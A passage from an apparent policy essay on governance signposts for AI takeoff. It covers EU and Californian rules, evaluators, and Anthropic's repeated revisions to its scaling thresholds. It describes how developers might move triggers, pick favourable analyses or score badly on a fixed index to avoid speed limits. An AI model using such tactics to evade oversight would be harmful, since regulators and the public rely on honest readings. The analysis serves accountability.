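| United States and China jointly | Incidents that either side reports | None | Warn each other |

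The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training computation passes 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a trigger in the full sense, but it only helps identify which companies to regulate, because a frontier model would pass it in every regime. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both passed it in 2025. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so they largely don't cover a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory.

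California's SB 53 comes closer to the evidence that matters by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But three months is a long time in a fast takeoff, and the companies write the summaries themselves. The state can fine a company for breaking the rules but can't order it to stop training. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

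Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the UK and U.S. testing institutes examined models only before public release and had no way to track the ones companies used internally. California adopted its reporting duty later that year, but the state agency that receives the summaries isn't a testing laboratory. The institutes have the expertise to interpret the evidence but no power to act on it. They are also slow compared with the pace of a fast takeoff, as the wait for AISI's Zero Energy result showed.

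President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and the Associated Press described it as a way for companies to police themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits it with encouraging companies to admit outside evaluators. In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". This gives the U.S. government someone to receive the signpost readings, which Sullivan and Feldman's proposal for tracking the eight worlds also needs. But Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. In a world that calls for a negotiated slowdown, better readings wouldn't speed up the president's decision if he opposed slowing down.

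The incident-reporting channel between the United States and China, which the White House announced in September, could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Neither government has promised to report that one of its companies has automated its research, though that is the information the other government would most want and the information most likely to start a race if it leaked.

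Some government action is too slow for a signpost to help. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold. Ten years later, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, but the U.S. Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, which depend on being hard to find. Replacing a fleet takes decades, so no signpost of takeoff speed could give the navy enough warning to do it in time, and it would need a hedge instead.

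### Thresholds that move

A trigger works only if nobody moves it when the measurement comes in. Anthropic has published its revisions, so outsiders can compare their dates with the progress of its models.

| Date | Change to the policy | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard must stop | It puts the standard into effect eight days later |
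| February 24, 2026 | It drops the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work | Two weeks earlier it had found that threshold increasingly hard to rule out |
| April 2, 2026 | It specifies that "doubling" means the rate of AI progress rather than researchers' productivity | Heavy users on its staff had reported a median twofold gain in productivity in November |
| By July 8, 2026 | It compares progress with the fastest extended period without much help from AI, rather than with 2018–2024 | Progress on Epoch AI's index had nearly doubled in pace in 2024 |

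All four changes made a threshold harder to reach or a standard easier to meet, and three came when a reading was near a threshold. A company avoiding its own triggers would be expected to make such changes, but so would one that discovers the problems with a definition only when it has to apply it. The last change is the easiest to defend because reasoning models caused much of the 2024 acceleration, so the old baseline might have set off an alarm about automated research when little research had been automated. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy.

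Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, took significant responsibility for it in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He acknowledged that Anthropic had let people think it was binding itself to pause. A reader commented on the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Outsiders who had planned around the old trigger now have reason to trust the new one less.

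Williams and Freund came to view the rewritten policy more favorably. Under the old policy, declaring that a threshold had been reached could mean expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. They think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. The November declaration is consistent with their view, since Anthropic announced a serious threshold once doing so had fewer consequences for the company. But METR had just published its assessment and a share sale was under way, so the softer policy may have had little to do with the declaration.

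The benefit of a trigger depends on honesty and on the strength of the response:

harm prevented = chance that the company declares the threshold × share of harm that the response prevents

Suppose a mild response would prevent 20 percent of the harm, and a company facing that response would declare the threshold crossed 90 percent of the time. The trigger would then prevent 18 percent of the harm on average. If a pause would prevent 60 percent of the harm but the company would declare the threshold crossed only 40 percent of the time, the trigger would prevent 24 percent. The pause is the better response unless the chance of a declaration falls below 30 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that getting more honest readings isn't enough to justify a weaker response.

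Companies can also have reasons to exaggerate. High scores appeal to investors, and alarming readings help a company that favors regulation. A company writing a prospectus has reason to disclose more risks, because it is more likely to be sued for hiding a risk than for overstating one. Outsiders therefore can't correct a company's reading by simply assuming it is too low.

### Letting outsiders look

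Amodei's remedy is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September and had begun working with some by November. He now wants a law requiring all frontier developers to have them.

METR's autumn assessment, a separate project, is the best evidence that such access can change what outsiders believe. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate was about 1.9. If informed outsiders were that far off, governments that rely on public data probably were too.

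Outside reviewers face limits when a company sets the terms of their access. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, but the reviewers worked only from the company's own internal report. METR saw far more in the autumn assessment, but it could publish less. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR accepted that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

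Anthropic made the redactions because the evidence could help its rivals go faster, and that is a serious concern. If publishing a signpost speeds up the race, it causes some of the harm the signpost is meant to warn about. Sharing the evidence with regulators is less of a worry, because officials can read it without passing it to competitors.

Evaluators also need someone to report to. An embedded expert who concludes that a company has crossed a dangerous threshold can't order it to stop. A rule that evaluators must inform a named official within days would address this problem. A company may also choose evaluators who are unlikely to embarrass it. Anthropic has reduced this problem by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

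Clymer and colleagues recommend that companies quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research. GovAI's proposal for confidential reports on research automation would provide more regular information. Confidential reports avoid helping competitors, but a government could respond to an alarming one by racing harder. Reporting to home governments would also divide the evidence, since Washington would learn about Anthropic and Beijing about Moonshot, and neither would know how large the gap between the two companies is.

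Amodei's November essay also proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Acceleration would then be a legal trigger rather than only a signpost, and it would need a definition that holds up under dispute. METR's reasonable analyses of the same company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so under a limit of two times, a company could choose an analysis that showed it complied. A law would have to fix the index, the baseline and the treatment of unreleased models in advance. Companies near the limit would then have a reason to score badly on that index, so regulators would need evaluators who could test the private models themselves, with questions the companies had never seen.
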